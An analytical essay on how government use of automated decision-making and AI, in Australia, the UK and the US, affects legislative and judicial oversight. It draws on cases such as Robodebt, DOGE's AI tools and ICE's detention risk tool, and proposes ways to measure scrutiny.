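In 2001 Australia's parliament added a section to the country's social security law under which the head of the department "may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) found similar provisions in 46 statutes, on subjects from migration to biosecurity. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* (January 2026) found them in 64. The two offices counted separately, so parliament did not necessarily pass 18 more in between.

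The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, treats such a provision as compulsory. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), updated in March, an agency needs express authority in legislation before a computer system can make an administrative decision under it. The office's *Automated decision making* (2025) already included this rule. The provision must also name someone, usually a minister or the head of the agency, who is legally treated as having made the computer's decision. This avoids the problem in *Pintarich*, the case about the tax office's computer-generated letter.

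The guidance warns agencies that Senate committees will ask whether such a provision would let a computer make decisions that call for discretion or judgement, whether the computer might apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual treatment, and whether the agency consulted the Attorney-General's Department. In one such exchange, reported in iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*, a committee asked Clare O'Neil, then home affairs minister, to assure it that software would not completely automate discretionary decisions. The committee also complained that the government had not explained why it needed automation at all.

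Parliament can ask these questions and still delegate the power. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to overhaul the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled Australians. Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), the parliamentary library's summary of the bill, mentions automation in the same line as a new way of setting prices. But iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", a term that includes exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind.

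The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives modest examples of what the computers would do, such as processing claims and payments. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, objected that the bill covered many types of administrative decision. Its university, UTS (2026), added that the bill removed many of the protections that apply when a human decides. Both sides may be right, because the government was describing its present plans, which an agency can change later without another vote, and the critics were describing what the text allowed.

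In July the lower house amended the bill to add a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. It also added an independent review in 2029. The reviewer must examine a list of subjects that includes appeal rights but not automation. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026).

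The obvious indicator for this kind of control is the share of automated decisions that a statute expressly allows a computer to make. Neither count, 46 or 64, gives that share, because one statute may cover ten decisions a year and another ten million. Even a share of 100% can reflect little control by the legislature. The 2001 section covers any decision that any officer may make under social security law, including kinds of automation that no one in parliament had imagined. It was in force throughout Robodebt but didn't make the averaged debts lawful, because it allowed the use of a computer, not the use of a wrong formula.

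It would be better to publish both the share of automated decisions covered by any authority and the share covered by a provision that names the type of decision. If a general clause covers all of an agency's ten million automated decisions but specific provisions cover only 200,000, the agency scores 100 per cent on the first measure and 2 per cent on the second. The gap shows how much the legislature has left for the agency to decide.

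Neither share counts AI-assisted decisions. The drafting guidance requires express authority only when the system itself makes the decision, so an agency can introduce software that recommends refusals without asking parliament, even if its officials accept every recommendation.

Australia's government accepted the Robodebt inquiry's advice to consider a single legal framework for automation. It consulted the public in November 2024 and announced in July 2026 that the attorney-general would lead the work, which remains unfinished. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports her complaint that there are "still no guardrails" across government.

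According to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), her bill would create a public register of automated systems, overseen by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, in addition to the disclosure, override and review rights already described. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a parliamentary tracking site, adds that agencies would have to assess the risks before automating and generally could not automate discretionary judgements. That last rule would be in tension with the NDIS legislation parliament had passed less than three weeks earlier. The site records no progress on the bill since the day Chaney introduced it.

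### Finding out what agencies run

Requiring a legislature's permission is only useful if the legislature can later find out what an agency did with it. In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) argue that the British Parliament mostly can't. Their premise is that software which turns policy into decisions works as a form of law. Unlike a bill, this software takes effect without public drafts, debates or votes, so ministers can put a policy into effect that Parliament has never seen.

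They blame some of this on weaknesses that Parliament had long before automation, such as crowded timetables, members who depend on the government, and shrinking time for debate. Select committees, which scrutinise departments, can examine a system once it is running but have little power to change or stop it. Software makes scrutiny harder because its data, code and design are usually hidden, whereas the text of a bill is public.

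Often even the supplier's identity isn't public. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards cite a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, which listed at least 55 automated systems in British government. The developers of 29 were unknown or undisclosed, and a committee can't question a company it can't identify. The health service's pandemic data contract with Palantir, an American software company, began in March 2020 for £1, under a fast-track procedure that required no published tender. The contract became public only after privacy activists asked questions, and its extension cost £23.5 million.

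The comparison with legislation sets a high standard, though. Parliament never voted on the staff manuals that told benefits officers how to treat a late form, and few members read them. If a program replaces a manual, we should compare what Parliament knows about the program with what it knew about the manual. Members could at least have understood the manual if they had asked for it. But a program applies its instructions the same way every time, which a manual never guaranteed, so a member who obtained the code would know more about what happens to constituents.

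Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards want the law to require an impact assessment of each system, during its design or before the government buys it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed something similar in the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*. Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making* reports that the government had "reservations" and argued that its data reforms and an existing transparency standard already dealt with the problem.

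Having Parliament inspect each system could weaken review by the courts, since a hurried vote might protect a bad program from judges. British courts may not question proceedings in Parliament, under a rule that goes back to the Bill of Rights of 1689. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards point out that if Parliament approved systems much as it approves laws, judges might have less room to examine how those systems were designed.

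Australia's aged care system suggests that legislatures can still act after the fact, if slowly. In November 2025 the government made a new assessment tool compulsory. Human assessors collected information about each older person, and the tool used it to set that person's funding level. Assessors could not override the result. Some people whose health had worsened asked for reassessment and were put in a lower category. By July 2026, iTnews reports, a Senate inquiry had heard of 834 requests for internal review, the Ombudsman was investigating, and the Senate had passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement rather than replace it.

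The lower house, where the government has a majority, had not passed that bill by July. The government later allowed changes to some results, but only "clearly incorrect" ones, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The senators won this partial concession most of a year after the tool was introduced. They could do so because the government doesn't control the Senate, and because older people and their families complained loudly about a loss they could see. People would not complain like this about a tool that failed to offer them money they never knew about.

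To measure scrutiny, researchers could start with the share of systems that an agency disclosed before using them. They would need the dates each system was disclosed and went live. The seven days' notice in the NDIS bill would count as disclosure, but a parliament that isn't sitting that week can't act on it, so counting the sitting days between the two dates would be more informative.

It is hard to calculate how often agencies disclose automation without knowing how many automate decisions. The OAIC looked at the websites of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed in their official information that they did so. None had published a policy on it. If all 23 automate, the disclosure rate is 17 per cent. But the OAIC didn't ask the agencies, and it found outside evidence of automation at only two of the others. If only those six automate,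 the rate is 67 per cent. The claim on Kate Chaney MP's website that at least 23 agencies were using automation goes beyond what the OAIC found. According to Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, the Law Council of Australia had already told a Senate inquiry that there needed to be more clarity about which government decisions involve automation.

Better figures may be coming. The OAIC has since put its recommendations into its official guidelines, according to its *ICON alert edition 30* (2026). The Attorney-General's Department notes that agencies must also describe automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. Researchers could repeat the 2025 search a year later to see how many of the other 19 agencies had already been automating decisions.

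Another indicator is the share of legislators' questions about automated systems that agencies answer with the information requested. If a member asks how many claims a program refused last year, the answer should contain a number. Counting replies is not enough, because a department could use generative AI to reply to every question on time without revealing anything. British ministers have piloted generative AI to draft answers to parliamentary questions.

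The share of important systems that an independent auditor has examined is the hardest of these measures to fake. It should count only completed audits whose findings went to the legislature, since an agency can announce an audit and then let it stall. Sweden's audit office produced much of what we know about automated decisions there by asking agencies for their figures, a power that outside researchers don't have.

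### Penalties written for patchy enforcement

Automation can also change a statute's effect without the legislature amending it. Rozenshtein argues that Congress sets harsh penalties expecting officials to pursue the serious cases and ignore most of the minor ones. AI could detect nearly every violation and start a case against each offender. Total punishment would then far exceed what Congress intended.

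Suppose a legislature sets a $500 fine for driving in a bus lane at a time when the police catch 2 per cent of offenders. On average, each offence costs the driver

0.02 × $500 = $10

Cameras then catch 90 per cent, and the average cost rises to $450. To keep it at $10, the legislature would have to cut the fine to about $11.

The argument holds only if the legislature had patchy enforcement in mind when it chose the penalty, the agency uses its new ability across the board, and people keep breaking the rule. The last condition matters because strong deterrence can reduce total punishment. If drivers commit a million offences a year before the cameras arrive, the police collect $10 million in fines. If the cameras deter 80 per cent of offences, drivers still pay $90 million, but if they deter 99 per cent, only 10,000 offences remain and the fines come to $4.5 million. In this example, total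 punishment falls below its original level once the cameras deter more than about 98 per cent of offences. Drivers can stay out of bus lanes fairly easily, but it is harder for people to stop overstaying a visa, which is Rozenshtein's main example, or to avoid mistakes on a complicated tax form.

The first premise is also difficult to establish. Legislators seldom say what detection rate they have in mind, and some may have wanted every offender punished. For them, complete enforcement delivers the law they voted for. Rozenshtein recognises that a president could make the same argument. The US Constitution tells presidents to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and a president who can no longer cite staff shortages might claim that this duty requires enforcing everything. A court might even see treating identical violations identically as fairer than leaving the choice to individual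 officers.

Rozenshtein describes a hypothetical system that finds every visa overstay, but gives no figures from a real one. An executive with such a system could still choose to enforce a rule completely in one city and barely at all in another, which should worry a legislature more than complete enforcement everywhere.

When an agency automates enforcement, it changes who has to get a bill passed. An executive that wanted to catch ten times as many offenders once needed money for inspectors, and legislators could stop it by doing nothing. If software makes the extra cases nearly free, legislators who dislike the result have to pass a law. In the United States the president can veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both houses. Legislators can still vote on automated enforcement by amending the statute. The Dutch did something like this when they moved speeding offences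 into administrative law, with fixed fines and cameras.

Congress can get around this by forbidding an agency to spend money on a particular kind of enforcement and putting the ban in a budget bill that the president would find hard to reject. Since 2014 it has used such bans to stop the Justice Department from interfering with state medical marijuana laws. But the bans have to be renewed with each budget, and they work best when enforcement costs money.

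To test Rozenshtein's claim, researchers would compare penalties per violation before and after an agency automates:

P = total penalties imposed ÷ estimated number of violations

Agencies know the top figure but not the bottom one, because nobody records undetected violations. A random sample can be used to estimate it. Tax authorities already audit randomly chosen returns to estimate how much people underpay, and a researcher with a camera could count cars in a bus lane on randomly chosen mornings. The sample has to be independent of the new software, or better detection will look like a surge in offences and P will seem to have hardly changed. Researchers should also check whether the legislature voted on the penalty after the change. The legislature has lost nothing if P rises from $10 to $450 and it has reconsidered the fine and kept it.

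### Regulations and money

Congress leaves much of the detail of American law to regulations, which agencies write under statutory powers. To repeal a regulation, an agency must normally take public comments and give reasons, just as it must to make one. AI can speed up the writing, and two news reports show how ambitious some officials are about using it.

The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* (2025) describes a plan, set out in a Department of Government Efficiency slide presentation dated 1 July 2025, to use an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and find those the law no longer required. DOGE expected to eliminate about half of the 200,000 by January 2026. According to the slides, the tool had already produced decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks and had written all of the deregulation at the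 consumer finance agency. A White House spokesman said no single plan had been approved.

A "decision" in this presentation was a judgement that a section could be removed, and the section stayed in force until the agency formally repealed it. The White House counted 646 deregulatory actions in the budget year that ended in September 2025. One action can remove many sections, and people proposed some actions without AI, so this count doesn't measure how much the tool achieved, but it suggests that the government was far from eliminating 100,000 regulations.

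The Transportation Department planned to write new rules with AI. ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) reports that officials demonstrated Google's Gemini to staff in December 2025 and hoped to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that the rules didn't need to be perfect and that "We want good enough." ProPublica's sources knew of one rule drafted with AI, an aviation rule that was still unpublished in January 2026.

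Whether Congress loses power when an agency repeals a rule depends on the statute. If Congress let the agency decide whether to have the rule, the agency may repeal it by following the procedure. If Congress ordered the agency to make the rule, repealing it overrides what Congress voted for. The DOGE tool was supposed to tell these cases apart, so its errors are the kind that would take power from Congress. A housing official told the Post that the tool had made several errors, including classing correctly worded regulations as misreadings of the law. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to skip public comment, where a legal exception allowed it, when repealing rules they considered plainly unlawful. An agency that relied on the tool and skipped comment would not hear from the people most likely to point out the mistake.

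Congress can overturn a new rule or a repeal by a simple majority in both houses, subject to the president's veto. From 1996 to 2024 it did so 20 times, while agencies issued some 3,000 or more rules a year. That baseline is so low that it is hard to argue Congress was keeping up before AI arrived. The useful indicator compares the number of rules changed in a year with the number that a committee or Congress's auditors examined closely enough to say whether the statute allowed the change. Many rules are routine notices about a single aircraft part or a bridge timetable, so researchers should count the important ones separately.

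Agencies have also used AI to choose spending to cut. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) describes a program that marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. The program read only the first few pages of each contract and sometimes valued contracts worth thousands of dollars at millions. ProPublica could identify about two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled by the time of publication. The cancelled humanities grants, selected partly with ChatGPT, are the clearest case in which nearly everything on the list was cut.

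When an agency cancels a contract, Congress loses control of the money only if it goes unspent or goes to something else. If the agency spends it on another contract for the same purpose, it has still done what Congress paid for. Under a 1974 law, a president who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress, and may withhold them for 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. Researchers should follow the money from each cancelled contract to the end of the budget year and add up what was neither spent on its original purpose nor cancelled by a vote of Congress. They should also record whether software selected the contract for cancellation.

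The second figure would probably be small compared with the first. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so close to the end of the budget year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. In September the Supreme Court let the government keep withholding about $4 billion of it while the case continued. Withholding the aid took only a well-timed letter to Congress. The humanities grants came to about 2 per cent of what Trump had asked to cancel.

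## Whether AI replaces officials who could refuse or object

An order to withhold money, cancel a grant or detain someone has no effect until officials carry it out, and they can refuse, stall, ask for the order in writing or tell a reporter. Courts and legislatures depend on these officials more than their formal powers suggest. Neither branch has its own staff inside the agencies, so both often learn of an abuse only because an official wrote something down or talked.

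O'Keefe and colleagues list the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the 2013 Snowden leaks among the scandals that insiders exposed. They say officials sometimes balk because US law protects employees who refuse to break the law, a later administration may prosecute those who do break it, and officials have their own moral and political commitments. AI has no such reasons to refuse or leak unless someone designs them in, so O'Keefe and colleagues think officials may give it their most controversial work.

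Insiders are an unreliable check, though. Robodebt ran for years after a government lawyer had questioned its legality in writing. But the advice remained on record, so the inquiry could use it.

### A model of the president's preferences

Rozenshtein describes an AI system that could make the cooperation of officials who could refuse or object much less necessary. He argues that the real limits on presidential control have been practical rather than legal. Nearly three million federal employees make far more decisions than a president can follow, and career officials can delay instructions, misread them or not know what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen.

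Rozenshtein next assumes that a model can learn what a president wants from speeches, executive orders and social media posts. It could then supply a presidential opinion on matters the president has never considered, such as a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food. Even a diligent president can attend to perhaps twenty or thirty issues. Officials would have to check their memos and recommendations against the model, and agencies could let it decide routine cases. From time to time, White House staff would show the president a sample of its decisions and correct any drift from the president's views. If all of this worked, millions of decisions would follow the president's wishes, and few would pass through anyone inclined to object.

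The premise about management is easy to accept, but the one about preferences is less certain. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith and Rozenshtein discuss a US attack on a boat in September 2025, in which a commander ordered a second strike. President Trump said afterwards that he wouldn't have wanted it. Rozenshtein, a scholar of the presidency, guessed that Trump would have ordered it if he had expected no bad publicity. It isn't obvious which account of the president's preferences a model should follow.

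Rozenshtein replies that the model only has to do better than the people who now guess what the president wants, and that it would help most with obscure matters. That is a fair standard, and the White House could test whether the model meets it by asking the model and the responsible appointees to predict the president's answers to a hundred minor questions. But on obscure matters, a president may have no preference until someone explains the issue, and the explanation then shapes the answer. Whoever trains the model and chooses the sample would gain much of the power that Rozenshtein assigns to the president.

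A cruder system with a single setting would avoid this difficulty because it would not have to infer what the president thinks. Rozenshtein points out that an agency could already build a model to score every asylum application and tune it to refuse or approve nearly everyone.

It is unclear whether agencies are willing and able to do this. The White House budget office told them in April 2025 to speed up their use of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). But Jack Goldsmith, the law professor who interviewed Rozenshtein, doubted that the government was competent to build a presidential model within three to five years, and Rozenshtein conceded that it probably couldn't at full scale. The best example in Rozenshtein's lecture is DOGE using AI to judge from employees' emails whether their work was essential, but it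 is weak evidence because Rozenshtein didn't know, in the later conversation, how far DOGE had got.

The law allows much of the plan, because presidents may direct their subordinates and federal employees have little privacy in their work email. But Congress often passes statutes that assign a decision to a particular official or require a judgement on each case. A system that gave the president's answer to every claim would violate such a statute, however well it had learned the president's views.

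In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that AI would add more to a president's power by sending information up to the president than by sending the president's preferences down. DiNapoli imagines a single system in the Oval Office, connected to separate AI agents for defence, diplomacy and so on, each with access to secret and public data. One example is Kennedy consulting such a system during the Cuban missile crisis. DiNapoli considers the system inevitable because company executives and federal employees increasingly use AI, and a president who didn't would fall behind them. That is a reason to expect pressure on presidents, but it doesn't show that they will give in to it. DiNapoli also asks whether the Constitution would let a president defer to the system. In a survey by SAP, a software company, 44 per cent of executives said they would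 let AI overturn a decision they had already planned to make.

The two designs would affect the other branches differently. A president with better advice still needs people to carry out the decision, and they can refuse. In DiNapoli's version, however, the system could displace the advisers who would have called a plan illegal, and DiNapoli warns that a flattering model could create an echo chamber. The system might also leave better evidence than an informal conversation. The Presidential Records Act may cover its prompts and answers, and Congress could make funding conditional on keeping them, although a president might claim executive privilege over the contents.

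### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

A change of settings in a much simpler program has already carried a president's policy into thousands of decisions. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, its officers can often choose whether to detain or release the person, with or without a bond. They are supposed to consider whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee. Since about 2013, officers across the country have used the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that adds up points and recommends what to do. A supervisor makes the final decision.

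Reformers hoped that the tool would reduce needless detention. Evans and Koulish (2020) found in *Manipulating Risk* that ICE had told supervisors from the start that they could override it to follow local policy. ICE later changed the scoring so that supervisors would disagree with the tool less often. In those years, the habits of local offices shaped the software, the reverse of what Rozenshtein fears.

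In 2015, under President Obama, ICE stopped its risk assessment tool from recommending release on bond. On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, it removed the recommendation to release altogether, so the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. The Department of Homeland Security said the change brought the tool into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

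*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. Arrests and attitudes rarely change overnight, so a sudden change in decisions probably comes from the software. Nationally, the share of people ICE released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent.

ICE made other changes to the tool at the same time. It cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. It also seems to have raised the risk scores. NYCLU's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (2020), a court filing for detained immigrants, reports that people who had entered unlawfully before 2014 used to get no points for it but now apparently got 14, when a total of 10 was enough to make someone high-risk. Hausman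 could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the missing recommendation.

Throughout this period, officers could still order a release, but they did so against the tool's advice only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them. By contrast, in one study that Hausman cites, judges setting bail in criminal cases rejected more than half of a tool's recommendations to detain. Hausman suspects that ICE officers follow the tool because they lack a judge's independence. So if officials can't safely disagree with their supervisors, they can stop acting as a check even when the agency hasn't replaced any of them.

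Outsiders had little chance to notice. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE did not show the tool's results to the immigration judges who review detention, and researchers needed more than six years of requests and litigation to obtain the tool's scoring rules.

### Separating the tool from the policy in New York

The fall was far steeper in New York, where detained immigrants sued in 2020. Federal judge Hellerstein's ruling in the case, *Velesaca v. Wolf*, reproduces figures that Hausman prepared for the plaintiffs.

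| ICE's New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 13,532 | 6,901 |
| Released without bond | 2,227 (16%) | 109 (1.6%) |
| Offered bond | 1,719 (13%) | 4 (0.06%) |
| Cases the tool rated low-risk | 874 | 322 |
| Low-risk cases detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

The figures are accurate apart from small errors. Hellerstein put the earlier rate of release and bond at "upwards of 30%", but it comes to 29 per cent. The ruling gives the later total as 6,788 in one place and 6,901 in another. The difference, 113, is the number of people released or offered bond, so 6,788 is almost certainly the number detained.

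The change of June 2017 does not explain the whole fall. Hellerstein noted that the rate had been around 40 per cent in 2013 and 2014, so if it averaged 29 per cent up to June 2017, it must have dropped well before then. The removal of the bond recommendation in 2015 may have contributed. New York's decline was also much larger than the national one, although every office used the same software. Some of the gap arises because the New York figures cover a longer period, but the plaintiffs argued that managers in New York had also adopted an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody.

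ICE denied that any such policy existed, pointing out that 2,108 of the 2,477 people its New York office arrested in 2019 had convictions or pending charges. Hellerstein answered that this couldn't explain an abrupt change around 2017. At the end of March 2020, he ordered the office to stop using practices stricter than those in force before 6 June 2017.

A later dispute suggests that local policy matters a lot. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* describes a 2022 agreement that entitled everyone ICE arrested in New York to a fair assessment for release. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), the detainees' lawyers alleged in March 2025 that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. Joe Biden was president for most of that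 time.

The national figures are the better evidence about the software's effect. In a February 2017 memo, John Kelly, then homeland security secretary, told immigration officials to follow Trump's new orders. Officers kept using the old tool for more than three months after that. Releases then dropped suddenly when ICE changed the tool, so the new settings probably had an effect that the memo had not. An email also announced the change to field offices, and some officers may have responded to that.

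### Elected control and job security

Goldsmith objected to Rozenshtein that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, and asked why an agency that does what the president wants should be compared to a dictatorship if its AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein answered that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system will obey the law, and that people should imagine a president they dislike having the same power. Rozenshtein also thinks that the president, Congress and career officials together may represent the public better than the president alone.

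The detention tool gives Goldsmith's side some support. Before 2017, ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people and almost none of its recommendations to detain them, so their overrides mostly kept people in detention. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2021) found that officers' disagreement with the tool varied with the political context and contributed to harsher scoring rules. People who value officials' freedom to object have to accept that officials will sometimes use it to push for harsher treatment.

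Officials have good reason to obey a president's lawful instructions, because voters elected the president. If voters choose a stricter immigration policy, an officer who quietly ignores it is accountable to nobody. This argument is weak when the instructions are unlawful, because voters also elect Congress, which passes the laws. In the New York case, the government never argued that a blanket refusal to release people would be legal. But the job protection that lets an official refuse an unlawful order also helps her obstruct a lawful one.

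American law has recently moved towards presidential control. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3, concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must be removable so that they stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint, and that it may affect administrative law judges and ordinary civil servants. The judge who hears the disabled worker's appeal could become easier to remove. Congress can still require agencies to follow set procedures, or to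 have a minimum number of commissioners present before they act.

In February 2026 the government's personnel office issued a separate rule that affects lower-ranking officials. It created Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career posts that involve making or advocating policy. EPI, a think tank, reports that the category could cover about 50,000 people, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce, and that agencies could quickly dismiss them for reasons including "subversion of presidential directives". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* adds that employees in the category lose the right to appeal against dismissal. They also can't take complaints of retaliation for whistleblowing to the Office of Special Counsel, as other federal employees can, and must use a process inside their own agency.

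The personnel office, OPM (2026), says the rule's aims are accountability and democratic responsiveness. On 3 June, Trump issued another executive order on the category, and three weeks later opponents expanded their lawsuit to challenge it (Protect Democracy, *Amended Complaint*, 2026). Although neither the rule nor *Slaughter* concerns AI, an official who objects to a system's settings now has more to lose, and if the agency can automate her work, it has less reason to keep her.

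### Measuring central control

If a shared system carries instructions from the centre into every office, the offices should start to decide alike. Researchers can compare how much approval rates vary between offices before and after the system arrives, using similar cases. They have to allow for chance, because small offices differ by luck alone:

V = variance of the office rates − average of [r(1 − r) ÷ n]

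Suppose each office decides 400 cases and approves about 40 per cent. Chance alone would give the offices' approval rates a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation falls from 10 points to 3, subtracting the chance variance shows that the real variation between offices has fallen from about 9.7 points to 1.7.

Less variation between offices can mean fairer treatment. A refugee's chances shouldn't depend on which city she lives in, and the Swedish auditors counted more equal treatment as a benefit of automation. But a fair system should still distinguish between different cases, and the worry is that offices stop doing so. In New York before June 2017, ICE detained without bond 53 per cent of low-risk people and 71 per cent of everyone it assessed, a gap of 18 points. Afterwards the figures were 96 and 98 per cent, a gap of 2 points.

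The number of days between a policy instruction and a change in outcomes shows how readily an agency responds to its leaders. The new settings came 108 days after Kelly's memo of 17 February 2017. A fast response is not a fault in itself, so researchers should also time the agency's response to court orders. According to NYCLU, an ICE official testified in November 2020, about 230 days after Hellerstein's order, that the New York office was still using the altered tool and had only added a worksheet. An agency that adjusts its software within weeks for the president but not at all for a judge has become less answerable to the courts.

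Objections are easy to count if staff record them. In *The Human Factor*, an earlier version of their study, Koulish and Calvo (2019) could measure officers' disagreement with the detention tool because officers put it in writing. Researchers could report recorded objections per thousand decisions, along with protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing that the law shields from retaliation. They should also note whether each objection favoured the person concerned and whether it changed anything.

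A low rate of objections may mean that nothing is wrong or that people are afraid to object. The rate can also fall, like the effective review rate, simply because automation increases the number of decisions. Agencies should therefore also publish how many people see enough of the system's work to object to it.

Finally, researchers can record how many people can change a system's settings, how many of them must agree to a change, and whether any of them works outside the agency's chain of command. When few people can change the settings, central control is easier, but a court also knows exactly whom to question. Who is told about a change matters just as much. According to The Intercept (2020), ICE told its field offices about the new settings in June 2017, but the public learned of them from a Reuters report in 2018.

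## Whether AI also strengthens courts, legislatures and citizens

Researchers needed more than six years to obtain the scoring rules of ICE's detention tool. Once outsiders have such documents, AI can help them understand the contents. A model can compare thousands of decisions, identify the update to the tool after which releases fell, and help a detainee write to a judge. Power between branches is relative, so an executive that doubles its output doesn't gain independence from the courts if they can also check twice as much.

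The optimistic argument is that if AI makes expertise easy to get, courts and citizens could gain more than agencies because they have less of it now. Agencies already employ economists, doctors and engineers, while a judge has a few clerks and a benefit claimant usually has nobody.

### Why agencies became hard to oversee

Caputo bases this case on the history of American administrative law since 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railroads. Judges and legislators couldn't work out what a reasonable freight rate was, so Congress eventually let the commission set rates. But judges couldn't tell whether the commission had set them well. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap, in which government has to become more sophisticated to deal with new technology, and its overseers then understand less of what it does.

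In response, judges mostly stopped asking whether an expert decision was right and turned to procedure, asking whether the agency had authority, kept a record, gave reasons and disclosed its evidence. A judge can check all of that without knowing any railway economics. The Depression and later the environmental laws brought more experts and more procedure to control them. During the deliberations over *Chevron*, which concerned air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

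Each requirement made particular decisions easier to review, but together they made government harder to follow. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, the limit for fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the statute asks for a "concise general statement". The children with asthma who will breathe the air can't pay lawyers to take part in this process, as a construction company can.

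Caputo sees *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* as attempts to make government understandable again by handing decisions to judges and the president. On this view, the Supreme Court has identified a real problem, but its solution sacrifices expertise that government needs. AI might make complex agencies understandable without simplifying them. A congressional aide could ask a model which assumption drives an agency's cost estimate and how the result changes under a different one. A claimant could learn which evidence she was missing. A court could correct a whole algorithm with one ruling, which it can't do with thousands of officials.

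Caputo expects AI to bring the largest gains in high-volume decisions such as benefit claims. AI can summarise the science behind a pollution limit, but it can't remove the uncertainty in that science. Using AI is riskiest where officials have to choose between values, such as cleaner air and cheaper electricity, because a model can make a political choice look like a calculation.

Caputo's argument depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of government. This could happen because checking an answer is usually cheaper than producing it, and one audit can cover every case a system decides. For example, if an agency's systems became twice as complex and the cost of auditing them rose from $10 million to $13 million, the condition would hold. If the cost rose to $20 million, the condition would fail, and Caputo accepts that the proposed reforms would then be one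 more layer of procedure.

### What the three proposals would let a court measure

Caputo's first proposal is a "Model and System Dossier", which an agency would add to its official record whenever it relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's purpose, data and test results, list every change to it, and name the official responsible. It would also cover what the human reviewers do and whether they actually use their discretion. A court could then compare error rates between groups of claimants, look up how often officials overrule the system, and check that the agency used the version it tested. In the humanities grants case, an honest dossier would have included Fox's question to ChatGPT from the start, and no one would have needed depositions to find it.

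The second proposal would require an agency to give notice and explain the expected effect when a new version of a system significantly changes the outcomes, the factors behind them, the groups affected or the basic design. Caputo argues that a change to the standard an agency applies effectively amends its rule, so the agency should follow the procedure for amending rules. A court could measure the change by running both versions on the same 1,000 old cases and counting the outcomes that differ. If ICE had run that test in June 2017, the new version of its system would not have recommended release in any of the cases.

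An agency could avoid a fixed notice threshold by making a series of small changes. If it must give notice only when an update changes the approval rate by at least two percentage points, ten updates of one point each could move the rate by ten points without notice. Courts should therefore compare each version with the last one the agency announced, not with the one before it.

Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical parts of a decision are reasonable if an independent auditor has checked the agency's system against a set standard. They would be more sceptical of an agency without such an audit. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Courts could measure what share of decisions came from an audited version of the system, how old the audit was, and how many of the auditors' findings the agency had fixed.

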